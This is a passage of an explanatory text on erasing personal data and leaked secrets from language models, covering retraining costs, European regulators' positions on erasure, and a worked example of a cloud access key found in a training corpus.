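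Retraining removes the influence of any record the team leaves out, because the new model never learns from it. The cost depends mostly on the size of the model and its corpus. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. If the invented company's model had 7 billion parameters and its corpus had 840 billion tokens, retraining would take about 3.5 × 10²² calculations. A modern graphics chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about 24,500 hours, which would cost about $60,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. The company could afford this once a year, but not for every request. A model a hundred times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would cost a thousand times as much.

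The company could save money by restarting training from a copy of the model made before the record first appeared. If the record appeared once at a random point, this would save half the work on average. But if it appeared seven times at random points, the first would come about an eighth of the way through, so restarting would save only an eighth. For a batch of a thousand requests, restarting this way would save practically nothing.

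Retraining can fail to remove the fact if it remains in text other people wrote. Retraining may also expose somebody else's information, as in Borkar and colleagues' experiments with email addresses, so the company has to repeat its leak tests on the new model.

### What a request for erasure can achieve

When a person asks a developer to erase her data, the developer can act promptly on everything outside the model by deleting her posts from the stored corpus, leaving them out of future training, removing pages about her from the chatbot's search results and blocking her phone number in answers. Removing what an existing model has learned is much harder. Chen and colleagues still list verifiable forgetting as an open research problem.

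European regulators have disagreed about whether data protection law covers the model itself. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model's parameters don't store personal data, so people could demand erasure from the training data or a chatbot's output but not from the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a stricter position in December 2024, saying that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of obtaining that data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. National authorities must judge this case by case, and they can order a developer that trained on data unlawfully to delete part of the data set or even the whole model.

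In its guidance, France's regulator, CNIL, expects developers to consider retraining but accepts measures such as output filters where retraining would be disproportionate. A filter can therefore satisfy some requests, even though the information is still in the model.

The choice of test matters under the Board's standard. Cooper and colleagues found that a model can memorise more than two-thirds of a book while most of it stays practically impossible to extract. A developer could argue that personal data that is memorised but equally hard to extract is anonymous. The argument would be weaker if the developer had published the model's parameters, and it would fail if someone found a better extraction method.

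People elsewhere may have fewer rights. Jennifer King, who studied chatbot companies' privacy policies, told Guo that the right to removal is usually understood to cover only data that people gave a company directly. She also doubted that Google had the systems to tell people whether their data was in its training set. The data may also have come through a third party, so a person may have to request removal in several places. Of 578 data brokers registered in California, 31 reported sharing data with or selling it to a generative AI developer in the past year.

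Suppose a woman asks the invented company to erase what it holds about her illness. The company can find and delete the posts from her own account. To find her brother's thread, it needs more information from her, such as his user name or the name of the forum. To keep the facts out of the model's answers, it would have to store a description of them, which is the sort of record she wanted it to delete. For a phone number, it could avoid this by storing only a hash made with a secret key, but it couldn't use a hash to recognise a paraphrase of her diagnosis. To answer her honestly, the company would list what it has deleted and blocked, give the date of the next model trained without the posts, and admit that the current model may have learned from them.

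### A working access key in the corpus

Suppose somebody tells the company that a public code project in its training data contains a working key to a small firm's cloud storage. The most urgent step is to have the key cancelled, because anyone could have copied it from the public page and no change to the model will make it secret again.

The key belongs to the small firm, so the company can't cancel it. The company should immediately contact both the firm and the cloud service, without using the key to explore the firm's files. The firm then has to replace the key in its own software and check its logs for unauthorized access. If an intruder could change files as well as read them, the firm also has to check whether any were changed.

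Next, the company should search the whole corpus for the key and delete every copy before the next training run. It should also find out why its detector missed the key. If the key had an unfamiliar format, the corpus may contain hundreds more like it, belonging to people nobody has warned. Finding and reporting those keys would do more good than removing one disabled key from the model.

Staff can then give the model the lines of code that came before the key and check whether it completes them. Because the key is random, a correct completion is clear proof of memorisation and a good reason to test for other secrets in that project. Staff can block the key by comparing hashes, so that the filter doesn't contain the key itself. If the model doesn't complete the key, another prompt might still work, but this hardly matters once the key has been cancelled. Retraining a model to remove a cancelled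 key would waste money.

The order would be different if the project had also contained a file of customers' medical records, which nobody can cancel. The company would have to immediately block what it could, test whether the model could reproduce the records, and probably withdraw the model if it reproduced them easily. Retraining might well be worth the cost in that case.
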